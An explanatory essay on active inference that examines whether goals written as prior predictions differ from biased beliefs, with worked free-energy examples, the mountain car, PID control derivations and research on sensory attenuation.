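# Goals written as predictions in active inference, and whether a goal can be told from a biased belief

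## What does it mean to call a goal a prediction?

Active inference is a theory of how brains, and artificial agents built along the same lines, perceive and act. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues have developed it since 2009. The theory says that an agent has a model that predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the agent can either revise the prediction or move to change what it senses. The theory treats wants as predictions too, so an agent that seeks warmth predicts that it will be warm and moves until the prediction comes true. Researchers have applied the idea to movement, dopamine, fatigue and depression. They have also argued for years about whether a prediction can serve as a goal, and how to tell such a goal from a mistaken prediction.

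A household thermostat takes the older approach of keeping its goal separate from its measurement. A sensor supplies the reading, say 17 degrees. A dial holds the setpoint, say 20, which is the target value for the quantity a control system senses and regulates. The thermostat runs the boiler while the reading is below the setpoint. The two numbers are easy to tell apart, because a broken sensor gives a false reading, but it would make no sense to call the setpoint false, even if a guest turned the dial to an odd value like 28.

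The idea that a loop of this kind captures purpose dates from 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published an essay on behaviour and teleology. It grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which failed. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, meaning action that reduces the gap between the current state and a goal.

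Suppose an agent without a dial expects its body to be at 37 degrees, but its senses report 35. An agent concerned only with accuracy would lower its estimate. This one keeps the expectation and shivers, or finds a coat, until its senses report 37. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a theory paper on fatigue and depression, describes bodily regulation in general this way. A homeostatic setpoint becomes the mean of a prior belief about the states the body should inhabit, and the range compatible with life becomes the spread of that belief, which is very narrow for blood oxygen and wider for blood pressure. The agent still compares a sensor reading with a stored number, as the thermostat does, but its 37 has the role of a perceiver's belief about its own temperature, while the thermostat's dial setting doesn't estimate anything.

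Control engineers normally keep the goal separate from the estimate of the world. In the standard design for noisy linear systems, one module estimates the state of the world, and a second module, which contains the goal as a cost function, computes an action from that estimate. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, gave this design and an active inference agent the same task of bringing a block to rest at a target on a frictionless surface. Instead of a cost function, the active inference agent had a model of the world with an imaginary spring that pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slowed it down. The agent's own pushes supplied the forces that the spring and damper would have exerted. Baltieri and Buckley describe this prior as a bias that makes the estimator infer "desired rather than observed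 states".

They then added an outside force that neither design had in its model. The conventional controllers drifted off target and their position estimates were wrong too, while the merged design coped. It did so through a mechanism that amounts to integral control, a textbook remedy for an unknown steady push. An engineer can add integral control to a conventional design too, so the result supports merging less than it appears to.

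### The terms

The theory expresses this in terms of probability. It uses a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden states of the world arise, change and produce observations. For example, a nurse needs such a model to judge whether a patient has a fever, because she can see only the thermometer reading. Her model has two parts. The prior is the probability of each hidden state before she takes the reading. One in ten patients on her ward has a fever, so the prior probability of a fever is 0.1. The likelihood is the probability of a reading given a hidden state. Her thermometer reads high for 90 percent of patients with a fever and 20 percent of those without one.

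The reading is high. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given the reading. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for fever and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for no fever, so the probability of fever is 0.09 out of a total of 0.27, or one in three.

Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model. In the nurse's model, a high reading had a probability of 0.27, so its surprise is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of zero. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, use the term "surprisal" to distinguish this quantity from the feeling of surprise.

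To find it, the nurse had to add up every way in which a high reading could come about. With two hidden states that is easy. For a brain facing an enormous number of possible causes the sum is out of reach, and variational free energy is the substitute. The agent holds a distribution q(x) over the hidden states x, its current best guess, and computes from that guess and the observation y:

F = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x, y) ] = D[ q(x) ‖ p(x | y) ] − ln p(y)

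The agent can compute the first form from its guess and its generative model. The second form shows why free energy, F, is an upper bound on surprise. Its last term, −ln p(y), is the surprise. The term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the guess is from the true posterior. D is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so F is never less than the surprise.

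If the nurse guesses that fever is a fifty-fifty matter, her free energy is 1.37. Moving the guess to one in three brings it down to 1.31, and no further thought will bring it lower. For that she needs a different observation. She could treat the patient, or hold the thermometer under a cold tap; a normal reading has a surprise of only 0.31. Perception, in this theory, closes the gap between free energy and surprise by improving the guess, and action lowers the surprise itself by changing what the senses deliver. (Agents that plan ahead score whole courses of action with a related quantity, expected free energy.)

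Precision determines which of the two happens. It is the inverse of variance, and it sets how much weight a prediction or a piece of evidence carries in inference. If the nurse expects a temperature of 37 with a precision of 4, and the thermometer shows 39 with a precision of 1, her new estimate is the weighted average, (4 × 37 + 1 × 39) / 5, which is 37.4. If the two precisions were swapped, her estimate would be 38.6. As her expectation becomes more precise, the thermometer affects her estimate less, until the estimate stays at 37 whatever the reading.

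*Allostatic Self-efficacy* uses that limit to turn a belief into a setpoint. Its model holds the prior fixed instead of updating it on sensory data, so the remaining error drives action, with a force proportional to the error times the precision of the prior. In the paper's simulation, an imaginary physiological variable returned to its setpoint after a disturbance of 1.5 units, and it returned markedly faster after the precision of the prior rose from 1 to 4.

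In this literature, a "belief" is any probability distribution the agent holds, even if it does not aim at truth or the agent could not put it into words. Hard-wired circuits in the hypothalamus and brain stem hold beliefs in this sense. Calling a setpoint a belief therefore does not settle whether it is a belief in the ordinary sense.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

We ordinarily explain an action by a belief and a desire. A rat presses a lever because it believes that the lever brings food and it wants food. Both are needed, since a hungry rat that knows nothing about the lever has no reason to press it, and neither does a full rat that knows what it does. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point out that the same pairing is found throughout the cognitive sciences, in psychological models that separate what an action leads to from what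 the result is worth, and in economic models that separate probabilities from utilities.

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit, meaning which should change when a mental state and the world disagree. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should drop the belief. If they want milk in the fridge, finding none is no reason to drop the desire, and they should go and buy some. A thermostat has a crude version of both directions of fit, since its reading should match the room's temperature and the room should be brought to the temperature set on the dial.

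### The claim, and what it set out to replace

Active inference gives up the pairing. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015) write in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* that desired outcomes are "simply those that an agent believes, *a priori*, that it will obtain". In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2014) write that "goals become prior beliefs". Van de Cruys, Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark (2020) put it more bluntly. In a line that Yon and colleagues quote, they see "no essential difference" between what an agent wants and what it predicts. If they are right, the hungry rat presses the lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later.

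The wording varies somewhat between papers. FitzGerald and colleagues describe outcomes that the agent believes it *will* obtain. *The anatomy of choice* defines goals as states that the agent believes it *should* end up in, and *Allostatic Self-efficacy* likewise refers to states that the body *should* inhabit. A cold night can falsify the belief that one will be warm, but not the belief that one should be warm, which is hard to tell from wanting to be warm. The equations contain the same probability distribution whichever verb is used, which is partly why philosophers still dispute what kind of state it is.

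The claim goes back to *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009). Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards. The agent typically learns a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and moves towards states with higher value. Friston and colleagues wrote that they "do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". They argued from biology that a creature survives only within a limited set of states, as a fish does in water, so an agent that avoids states improbable for its kind will stay alive.

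They report that friends and colleagues invariably replied that such an agent should shut its eyes or sit in a dark room. They answered that nobody can keep this up, because dehydration or low blood sugar eventually sets in, and those states are also surprising. But they are surprising only under a model that already predicts a fed and hydrated body, so the preference for food and water is in the prior.

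Friston and colleagues demonstrated this with the mountain car, a standard puzzle in which a car must park on top of a hill too steep for its engine. The car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Instead of rewarding the car for reaching the top, they built an artificial landscape whose forces carried it to the summit from anywhere. They switched off the agent's ability to act and pushed the car at random for 16 trials while the agent learned how things move in that landscape. Then they put it in the ordinary landscape, with action on and further learning off. The agent expected forces to carry it to the top. Those forces didn't exist there, so it produced them with the engine. It reversed up the opposite slope, swung back, reached the summit and kept pushing gently to avoid sliding off. When the simulation added a gusting wind, the engine countered it almost exactly,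 and the path hardly changed.

Later papers explained why the group wanted to do without reward. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* objects that psychologists define reward as whatever reinforces behaviour, so "it is circular to use reward to explain behavior". Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, make the same objection to value, since optimal behaviour maximises value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They instead absorb the cost function into the prior, so that the agent expects its states to change in the way that would minimise cost and acts to make them do so.

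The charge of circularity is weaker than it sounds, because inferring an agent's priors from the states it frequents is circular in the same way. The group answers that evolution favours creatures whose priors keep them alive, but evolution could just as well favour creatures with useful rewards. Modellers also convert freely between rewards and priors. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* converts the payoff of each outcome into a prior probability with a softmax, a function that gives exponentially more probability to higher payoffs. At a sensitivity of 1, two outcomes worth 0 and 2 units get priors of about 12 and 88 percent, before the agent has considered its chances of reaching either. FitzGerald and colleagues go the other way and read the logarithm of a state's prior probability as its utility. These models therefore still contain utility, but they express it as a prediction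 and no longer label it a preference.

### A test for goals, and a difficulty

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers developed from the thermostat and similar devices, treats an organism as a hierarchy of loops, each of which keeps its input near a reference value. Powers wrote, "Control systems control what they *sense*, not what they *do*" (quoted in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*). The theory suggests a test for any system, the setpoint criterion, under which an internal variable is a goal if the system acts to bring what it senses to that variable's value and resists disturbances away from it.

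The thermostat's dial setting meets the criterion because the boiler heats the room back to 20 degrees after a window is opened, and if the dial is turned to 22, the room warms to 22. The sensor reading correctly fails, because if someone holds a match to the sensor, the boiler cuts out and the room cools, moving further from the false reading. The criterion also picks out the 37 degrees of the shivering agent, the resting point of the imaginary spring and the summit in the mountain car's model.

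Buckley and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated agent on a line with a heat source. The agent starts at a temperature of 20 and has a target of 4. The target is written into its model as the claim that temperature drifts to 4 on its own. No such drift exists in the simulated world, and the agent stays at 20 unless it moves. At first it cannot move, and it estimates its temperature as somewhere between 20 and 4 because it gives equal weight to its model and its senses. Once it can move, it travels along the line until it senses a temperature of 4. Buckley and colleagues call the target parameter T_desire and describe such expectations as encoding the organism's desires.

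The builders of the same agent could have designed it for a place where temperatures do drift to 4 degrees, described that place correctly in its model, and then sent it somewhere else by mistake. Its equations and movements would be the same, but the 4 degrees in its model would now be a false belief about the local climate, which the agent happens to make true by walking.

The mountain car has nearly that history. Its agent learned, roughly but correctly, how things moved in the training landscape. The experimenters then removed that landscape and prevented the agent from correcting what it had learned. Its expectation of being carried to the summit was an accurate belief that had gone out of date. That expectation counts as a goal because the experimenters wanted the car on the summit and had arranged the training to get it there.

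Looking for a familiar control mechanism doesn't help tell a goal from a biased belief either. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, describes another result by Baltieri and Buckley, which shows that under simple assumptions the equations of active inference reduce to PID control. This standard feedback method computes its correction from the error, the error's accumulated past and its rate of change. The controller's setpoint is then the same number as the expected state in the generative model. If a goal is an expectation that action makes true, it looks the same from outside as a false expectation that action makes true. The two heat-seeking agents, one that wants 4 degrees and one that is wrong about the weather, both walk back to 4 degrees when pushed off their spot.

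## How can a prediction cause an action?

Both heat-seeking agents walk because moving lowers their free energy by changing their sensory input. Perceiving also lowers it, by changing their estimate. In the simplest version of active inference, the agent doesn't plan. It repeatedly takes a reading and makes the small adjustment that lowers free energy fastest, a method called gradient descent.

Statisticians have long used gradient descent to adjust estimates in this way. Active inference is unusual in also adjusting muscle activity to minimize the same quantity. A simple example with one hand on a ruler shows what follows from this.

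### A hand at 0 and an expectation of 10

Suppose a hand rests at the 0 mark, and the agent's model contains a prior expectation that the hand is at 10. Call the sensed position s, the agent's estimate of the position μ and the prior expectation η. If all the uncertainty is bell-shaped, and we leave out constants, the free energy is

F = ½·πs·(s − μ)² + ½·πp·(μ − η)²

The first term grows with the gap between the reading and the estimate, and the second grows with the gap between the estimate and the prior. The weights πs and πp are the precisions of the senses and the prior. Let πs be 1 and πp be 9, so the agent trusts its prior much more than its senses.

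If the estimate starts out accurate, at 0, the free energy is ½ × 9 × 100, or 450. Perception then moves the estimate to the value with the lowest free energy, which is the same kind of weighted average that the nurse used for her patient's temperature:

μ = (πs·s + πp·η) / (πs + πp) = (1 × 0 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 9

Free energy is now 45. The hand is still at 0, but the agent's best estimate puts it at 9. The goal has distorted perception, and further inference can't correct this, because no other estimate has a lower free energy while the hand stays there.

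Action can change only s. The slope of F with respect to s is πs·(s − μ), which is −9 here, so free energy falls if the hand moves up the ruler. As the hand rises, the estimate rises a little too:

| Hand (s) | Estimate (μ) | Gap (μ − s) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 11.25 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As long as η stays fixed, the hand ends at 10 for any precisions above zero, because that is the only position where the reading, the estimate and the prior all agree. The precisions affect how fast the hand gets there and what the agent perceives on the way. If they are swapped, so that πs is 9 and πp is 1, the first estimate is 1, which is nearly right. But the push on the hand is the sensory precision times the gap, so it is still 9, now from 9 × 1 instead of 1 × 9. If the estimate settles quickly compared with the hand, both hands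 travel to 10 at the same speed, and someone watching them could not tell which agent was badly wrong about where its hand was.

An agent with a perfectly accurate estimate would not move. The push depends on the gap between the reading and the estimate, and the prior affects the hand only by pulling the estimate away from the reading. Movement in this version of the theory therefore requires some misperception. Its defenders respond by appealing to sensory attenuation, a temporary reduction in the precision of sensory evidence about one's own body during movement.

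Published simulations show the same distortion. The heat-seeking agent of Buckley and colleagues misjudged its own temperature before it could move. The error disappeared when they made its sensory readings far more precise than its model. When the readings and the model had equal weight, free energy fell once through inference and fell further when the agent began to walk. In Baltieri and Buckley's simulation of the block and the imaginary spring, the block reached its target even though the agent's estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate, which they call the "most striking feature".

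### From the prediction to the muscles

The slope tells the agent that s should go up, but not which movement would raise it. Free energy doesn't contain the action at all. To find out what an action does to free energy, the agent needs to know how its sensory input changes when it acts:

change in action = −(change in s per unit of action) × πs·(s − μ)

Buckley and colleagues gave their heat-seeking agent the first factor directly, as the slope of the temperature at its current position. If the sign of that slope had been reversed, the agent would have moved away from its target.

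Working out which muscle commands produce a given sensation is notoriously hard. Active inference tries to avoid this problem by using action to control only the signals from sensors in the muscles and joints. On this account, the brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of those signals instead of a command. A reflex, like the one that makes a knee jerk, then contracts the muscle until the signals match the prediction. A reflex is enough because the link between a muscle's contraction and its own length sensors is simple. Other sensations, such as the sight of the hand closing on a cup, follow as a side effect.

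This makes the last step easy, but the brain must still work out which joint angles go with holding the cup, and it now uses the generative model to do so. Buckley and colleagues also note that their simulation doesn't distinguish between kinds of sensation, and their agent acts on temperature directly.

### What happens if the expectation can learn

The hand reached 10 because η stayed at 10. Suppose instead that the prior also slides down the free energy slope, at a learning rate β, while action moves the hand at a rate α and the estimate settles quickly. Putting the settled estimate back into the formula gives F = ½·k·(s − η)², where k is πs·πp / (πs + πp). The hand and the prior then change as follows:

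ds/dt = −α·k·(s − η)

dη/dt = β·k·(s − η)

The hand moves up towards the prior while the prior moves down towards the hand, like two people walking towards each other along a ten-metre path. Where they meet depends only on their relative speeds. In the equations, the quantity β·s + α·η never changes, so if the hand starts at s0 and the prior at η0, both end at

(β·s0 + α·η0) / (α + β)

The prior η works as a goal to the extent that the agent acts faster than it learns, even when the equation and η's starting value stay the same. If the hand starts at 0 and η starts at 10, an agent that doesn't learn moves its hand to 10, and η has worked as a goal. If the agent can't act, η falls to 0 to match the evidence, as an ordinary belief would. If it acts and learns at equal rates, the hand and η meet at 5, and if learning is a tenth as fast as action, they meet at about 9.1.

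A more precise prior raises k, which speeds up the hand's movement and the learning equally. The hand and the prediction therefore still meet in the same place, so greater confidence in the prior doesn't stop learning from changing the goal.

This illustration has one variable and no noise, and only the prior's starting value holds it in place. A brain could anchor η with further expectations, or genes could fix it. The theory also assumes that learning is slow. In the scheme that Buckley and colleagues review, the activity that encodes estimates changes fastest, connection strengths change more slowly, and the gains that encode precision change slowest. The prior would therefore hardly move during a single reach.

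But small losses in the prior add up. Suppose learning is a tenth as fast as action, and something repeatedly knocks the hand 10 units below wherever it has settled. After each knock, the hand moves most of the way back up and the prior drops by 10/11 of a unit. After eleven knocks, the agent's goal is 0. (Knocks from both sides would cancel out.) A lasting goal therefore needs some protection from learning. The model of bodily regulation in *Allostatic Self-efficacy* provides this by holding the prior fixed. Planning agents that learn their preferences from experience have a related problem.

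### An agent that expects to move in loops

The one-step scheme can handle much more than a fixed position. Writers on active inference distinguish the generative model from the generative process, the real chain of causes behind an agent's sensations. The two can differ, and *A tale of two densities* argues that the model works as a control system that keeps an organism within the states typical of its kind. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston and colleagues write of the mismatch between model and world that "it is this discrepancy that action tries to conceal".

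In their first demonstration, the agent's model differed greatly from its surroundings. The model was a Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations from Edward Lorenz's 1963 study of convection. A point that obeys these equations circles one of two lobes, crosses to the other at irregular intervals and never repeats its path. Nothing in the agent's surroundings moved like that. Without action or outside forces, its three coordinates decayed to zero.

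Friston and colleagues gave the expected motion a log-precision of 16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of exp(−8), or about 0.00034. This is tiny compared with the movements the model predicted, so sensory evidence could barely change the prediction, and action had to reduce nearly all of the error. In their first simulation run, with no disturbance, the agent traced out the butterfly-shaped path through its own action. In the second, they pushed one coordinate with a smooth outside force, and the agent countered the push so well that the path hardly changed. In the third, they applied the same force but switched action off, and the agent drifted randomly around zero.

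The third run rules out the surroundings as the cause of the loops. It also corresponds to the first row of the table for the hand, where a confident prediction has changed the estimate but the world has not yet changed.

The example, which Friston and colleagues call "almost trivial", complicates the setpoint criterion. A thermostat returns to one number, but the Lorenz agent follows a rule for how fast and in which direction to move at each point, so a test for goals would have to look for patterns of movement as well as fixed values. The agent also gains nothing by moving in a Lorenz pattern. The experimenters chose the pattern, and the agent kept to it as firmly as it would have kept to a healthy body temperature. Resistance to disturbance is evidence that an expectation controls behaviour, but it doesn't show that the expectation is good for the agent.

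### The mountain car, before and after training

The mountain car shows how an expectation of this kind can come from experience. Friston and colleagues first built a training landscape in which a car left to drift would spend most of its time at rest near the summit, at position 1. They chose this target in advance, then added an artificial force that varied with the car's position and speed, and adjusted it until the drifting car would mostly be found there. The agent's model already included the random pushes applied during training, so the agent did not learn them as part of the landscape.

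Friston and colleagues turned a belief into a goal by switching learning off and action on between training and test, which are opposite extremes of the hand formula. During training, the agent could learn but not act (α was zero), so its expectation changed to fit the world. During the test, it could act but not learn (β was zero), so it had to change the world to fit its expectation.

They say it would be interesting to see the agent adapt to the ordinary hill. The hand formula suggests that with learning left on, the expectation would drift towards the real landscape, though perhaps not far, because the car's model has no term for its own engine. When the engine carries the car uphill, the motion the car senses matches its expectation of a helpful landscape, so little error is left to correct that expectation. In the same way, the agent never perceived the gusting wind that its engine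 countered.

They also reduced the agent's confidence in what it had learned by lowering the precision of the expected motion. With the first reduction, the car still climbed, but only after rocking back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower precision it got stuck in a repetitive movement at the bottom of the hill, and at the lowest it stayed in the valley. They compare these changes to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine may encode the precision of expectations. The simulation is consistent with that idea, but it contains no dopamine, and many other ways of weakening the controller would also leave the car in the valley.

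In the hand example, lowering the precision of the prior only slowed the hand down. The car probably differs because it needs momentum to get over the slope, and friction reduces that momentum, so a push that is too weak never gets it over. Precision doesn't affect the end point when there is no obstacle between the agent and its target.

A sceptic could object that the artificial landscape already contained the solution. Friston and colleagues accept that one could say they had "done all the hard work", but reply that the agent only had to optimise a model of what it perceived, not a course of action. They add that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". Their reply reasonably explains how the car learned, but it makes it harder to say that the car has a goal.

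Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, removed the training. They gave the agent the shape of the hill and a false belief about friction. Real friction was the same everywhere, but in the agent's model it changed with position. It was negative almost everywhere, so the agent expected the car to speed up instead of slowing down. The model contained strong ordinary friction only near the summit. The agent used the engine to make these expectations come true. On the first attempt, the car rushed around the valley until it came across the summit, where it braked hard and stayed.

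The designers then added a variable for satiety, which rose while the car was parked at the summit and faded afterwards. Once sated, the car rolled down to the valley floor and rested there until the satiety wore off, then drove up again. The designers still supplied the goal, because they had to choose where the friction would be. But the car's model contained nothing as recognisable as "I will be at the summit". Someone who inspected it would have found a mistaken theory of friction, and might well have classed it as a belief.

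### The same scheme in an engineer's controller

PID control can also be derived from active inference. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) give the full derivation in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, and cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of industrial controllers use PID or its simpler form, PI.

In a car's cruise control, the proportional term (P) opens the throttle in proportion to the error in speed. The integral term (I) keeps opening it on a long hill until the error is gone, and the derivative term (D) damps the swings that the other two can cause.

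Baltieri and Buckley start with an agent that senses its speed, its acceleration and the rate at which its acceleration changes. In its model, speed returns to the target by itself. They assume that the agent gives its readings much less weight than its prior, and that it expects the return to be almost instantaneous, with a decay rate of 100,000 in the simulations. Together, these assumptions keep the estimate μ equal to the target η whatever the car is doing.

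They also assume that an extra unit of action raises each of the three sensed quantities by one unit. That isn't true of any real car, but it gets the direction right. The rule for action then becomes

da/dt = πs·(η − s) − πs′·s′ − πs″·s″

where s′ and s″ are the sensed acceleration and its rate of change, each with its own precision. Adding this up over time gives, apart from a constant,

a = πs·∫(η − s) dt + πs′·(η − s) + πs″·d(η − s)/dt

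These are the integral, proportional and derivative terms, in that order. Their strengths, which engineers call gains and often tune by trial and error, are the precisions of the three sensory readings.

Baltieri and Buckley tested a PI version on a simulated car with a target of 10 km/h. After 150 seconds they applied an outside force, such as wind, that the controller's model did not include. The car soon returned to its target speed. In another test they tried three settings for the precision of the prior. The response to the outside force did not change, but when they lowered the target from 13 to 10 km/h, the car adjusted to the new target faster at the higher settings. The hand example behaves similarly. When the prior is much more precise than the senses, k is almost equal to πs, so the precision of the prior no longer affects how quickly the hand recovers from a knock. It still affects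 how quickly the estimate moves to a new η.

The controller could also adjust its own gains by reducing free energy. In 20 simulated cars with different starting values, this cut the total error after a disturbance, but it also made the cars more sensitive to noise in their readings and made their speed vary more.

The derivation is good evidence that one-step active inference can do at least what ordinary feedback control does. It is weaker evidence that ordinary controllers have beliefs about the world, because the two match only when the agent's estimate no longer depends on the reading. The agent's "belief about its speed" is then just the number set on the dial, and an engineer could stop calling it a belief without changing the controller.

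*Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) uses a single adjustable parameter to move between that extreme and accurate perception. In its model, the state moves to the target over a time τ. If τ is very short, the estimate stays at the target and the agent becomes a PI controller, a limit that the survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) also derives. If τ is very long, the agent becomes a plain filter, which tracks the state without pulling the estimate towards the target.

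They illustrated this with a simulated weight on a spring, and at first let the agent only watch. With 1/τ set to 0.1, the agent's estimate stayed close to the weight's real position. With 1/τ set to 8, the estimate was close to the target and far from the weight. When they let the agent act, higher values of the same parameter made it push harder, overshoot and oscillate.

This is inconvenient for a robot. Pio-Lopez, Nizard and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and robot control*, ran the scheme on a simulated arm with seven joints and varied the noise in its vision and joint sensors to find out when control stayed accurate. Baioumy and colleagues later used a real seven-jointed arm and reported performance that rivalled the best existing controllers. But they found the coupling of perception and action hard to work with, because tuning the controller changes the estimate, and a slight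 change to the estimator can make the controller unstable. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, list the biased estimate among the practical limitations of the standard design. They developed a version without the bias that outperformed the standard controller on a real arm.

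## Can one state say both where the hand is and where it should be?

In active inference, reaching for a cup starts with a prediction that the arm is already moving. The arm is still, so its senses contradict the prediction. If the brain trusted those senses, it would correct the prediction as it corrects any other mistake, and the arm would stay where it was. The hand on the ruler did not have this problem because its expected position stayed fixed. In larger models, the expectation is an estimate that evidence can revise, so something has to prevent that revision until the arm moves.

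According to the theory, sensory precision drops briefly, which lets the prediction persist until the reflexes make it true. This drop is called sensory attenuation. Brown, Adams and colleagues simulated the process in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (2013) and used it to explain an illusion in which people press harder than they think they do.

### A simulated press

Their agent can press a finger against its own hand. Touch registers the total force on the skin, while proprioception, the sense of one's own muscles and joints, registers only the force that the agent produces. The agent has to infer from these two signals how much of the force is its own. Its model contains an internal cause and an external cause, each of which triggers a force that fades with a time constant of about 400 milliseconds. The model does not include the agent's reflexes.

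In the agent's model, sensory precision falls as the agent's force rises, and a parameter γ sets how strongly. To make the agent press, Brown and colleagues gave it a prior belief that the internal cause would rise briefly to 1, with a log-precision of 6 (a standard deviation of about 0.05). With γ at 6, the belief persisted and the agent pressed almost exactly as predicted. When γ was 2, sensory evidence outweighed the belief, so the agent confidently inferred that nothing was happening and its action was "profoundly suppressed". Brown and colleagues compare this to athletes who choke under pressure because they attend too closely to their own movements.

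They then lowered γ in steps from 6 to −4. The force weakened gradually, and at γ = 2 it was still about half its maximum, which fits poorly with their description of the earlier run at γ = 2 as a failure to move. A safer conclusion is that the agent presses more weakly the more precision it assigns to the evidence of stillness. The hand on the ruler reached 10 at any precision, but it had unlimited time, whereas the belief that starts the press lasts only a moment.

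Reducing sensory precision everywhere would also disrupt the reflex, which depends on the same mismatch between prediction and sensation. In an endnote to *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese (2017) explains that errors travelling up to the brain have to be given less weight, while errors going out to the muscles keep theirs. When someone watches another person move, both have to be given less weight, or the watcher would copy the movement.

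### Pressing too hard

Psychologists also use the term "sensory attenuation" for a measurable effect in which a touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves. In the force-matching task, a lever presses on someone's left index finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the pressure. People press too hard when they do this with their right index finger, but they come much closer when they set the force with a joystick or slider.

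Brown and colleagues explain this by assuming that people report the lower end of their 90 percent confidence range for a force, rather than their best estimate. Suppose a machine presses with 2 newtons, and the person's range is 1.8 to 2.2. They report 1.8. If they press with 2 newtons themselves, attenuation makes them less certain and the range widens to, say, 1.4 to 2.6, so they report 1.4. They therefore have to press harder than the machine before they are confident of having matched it. In the simulations, the agent's own force exceeded the matching external force at every level tested, and the results closely resembled those from human volunteers.

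An experiment by Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, counts against this explanation. They gave 24 people pairs of taps on the left index finger and asked which tap felt stronger. Sometimes people triggered the first tap with their right hand, and sometimes a motor delivered it without their doing anything. Taps that people triggered felt about a quarter of a newton weaker than identical taps they had not triggered, but people distinguished between forces just as precisely in both cases. Brown and colleagues' explanation requires them to be less certain about the taps they triggered.

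Precision did fall when participants moved the arm that received the tap, whoever triggered it. This fits the theory's account of movement, although the extra signals from a moving arm might blur the touch without changing how the brain weights it. The review *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) cites similar evidence from electrical recordings. The brain's response to stimulating a nerve in the arm drops shortly before the muscles become active, as the theory predicts. But it also drops when someone else moves the arm, even though there is then no intended movement to protect.

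The older explanation of the illusion uses a forward model, which takes a copy of each motor command and predicts how the movement will feel. The brain then cancels part of the predicted sensation. Brown and colleagues objected that the forward model can't explain why sensations caused by an experimenter also feel weaker while people are moving. Kilteni and Ehrsson's results suggest that this weakening is a separate effect, so the forward model doesn't have to explain it.

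Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, fitted a forward model to force-matching data from four studies. The model fitted best with the brain dividing the sensation by some factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount. People's matching forces also varied more when they pressed directly, as expected if the motor prediction adds its own noise.

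Wiese prefers Brown and colleagues' account, partly because of studies of tickling. In an early study, people found their own touch more ticklish when a robot delayed or diverted it, as the forward model predicts. A later study hid these disturbances from participants and found no such difference, which suggests that attention matters too. The forward model currently explains force matching better, but a cut in precision could still help people start to move.

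### When attenuation fails

People with schizophrenia press less hard than other people in the force-matching task, which makes them more accurate. Brown and colleagues simulated this by reducing sensory attenuation. So that the agent could still move while trusting its senses more, they also raised the precision of its higher-level expectations by four log units, a factor of about 55. The agent then matched forces accurately, but it falsely believed that when it pressed its finger on its hand, something external pushed the hand back against the finger.

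This false belief follows from the way the reflex works. The reflex acts only while the felt force is below the predicted force, so the felt force always falls short during a press. An agent confident in both its prediction and its senses has to explain the shortfall, and the only explanation its model allows is an opposing force. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams et al., 2013) compares this kind of reasoning to that of a driver with an oversensitive warning light, who starts to suspect the garage when it finds nothing wrong and the light keeps flashing.

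Brown and colleagues connect the result to delusions of control, in which people believe that someone else is causing their actions. Healthy volunteers with more delusional beliefs also show less weakening of self-touch. But if the weakening doesn't depend on precision, as Kilteni and Ehrsson's results suggest, a smaller effect in schizophrenia isn't good evidence of a precision problem. Limanowski and colleagues note that faulty predictions could also cause the smaller effect, and that few studies test both possibilities.

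The evidence on Parkinson's disease is mixed. Brown and colleagues speculated that patients attenuate their senses normally but hold their predictions about movement too weakly. In *Sensory attenuation in Parkinson’s disease is related to disease severity*, all patients still pressed too hard when matching forces, which fits that idea. But Limanowski and colleagues cite recordings in which patients off medication showed little or none of the usual drop in the brain's response to nerve stimulation, and medication restored the drop.

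### A useful mistake

Wiese argues that if the brain discounts its senses whenever it starts a movement, its estimate of their precision is wrong. Signals from a resting arm are as reliable just before a movement as they were a second earlier, but the brain treats them as unreliable. Wiese contrasts this with the tolerable error of a watch that loses ten seconds a day. A more accurate watch would be at least as useful, but an agent with a more accurate precision estimate would struggle to move, or would have to hold its predictions so firmly that it inferred imaginary forces. Metzinger, in *The Problem of Mental Action*, similarly calls the start of an action "a functionally adequate form of self-deception".

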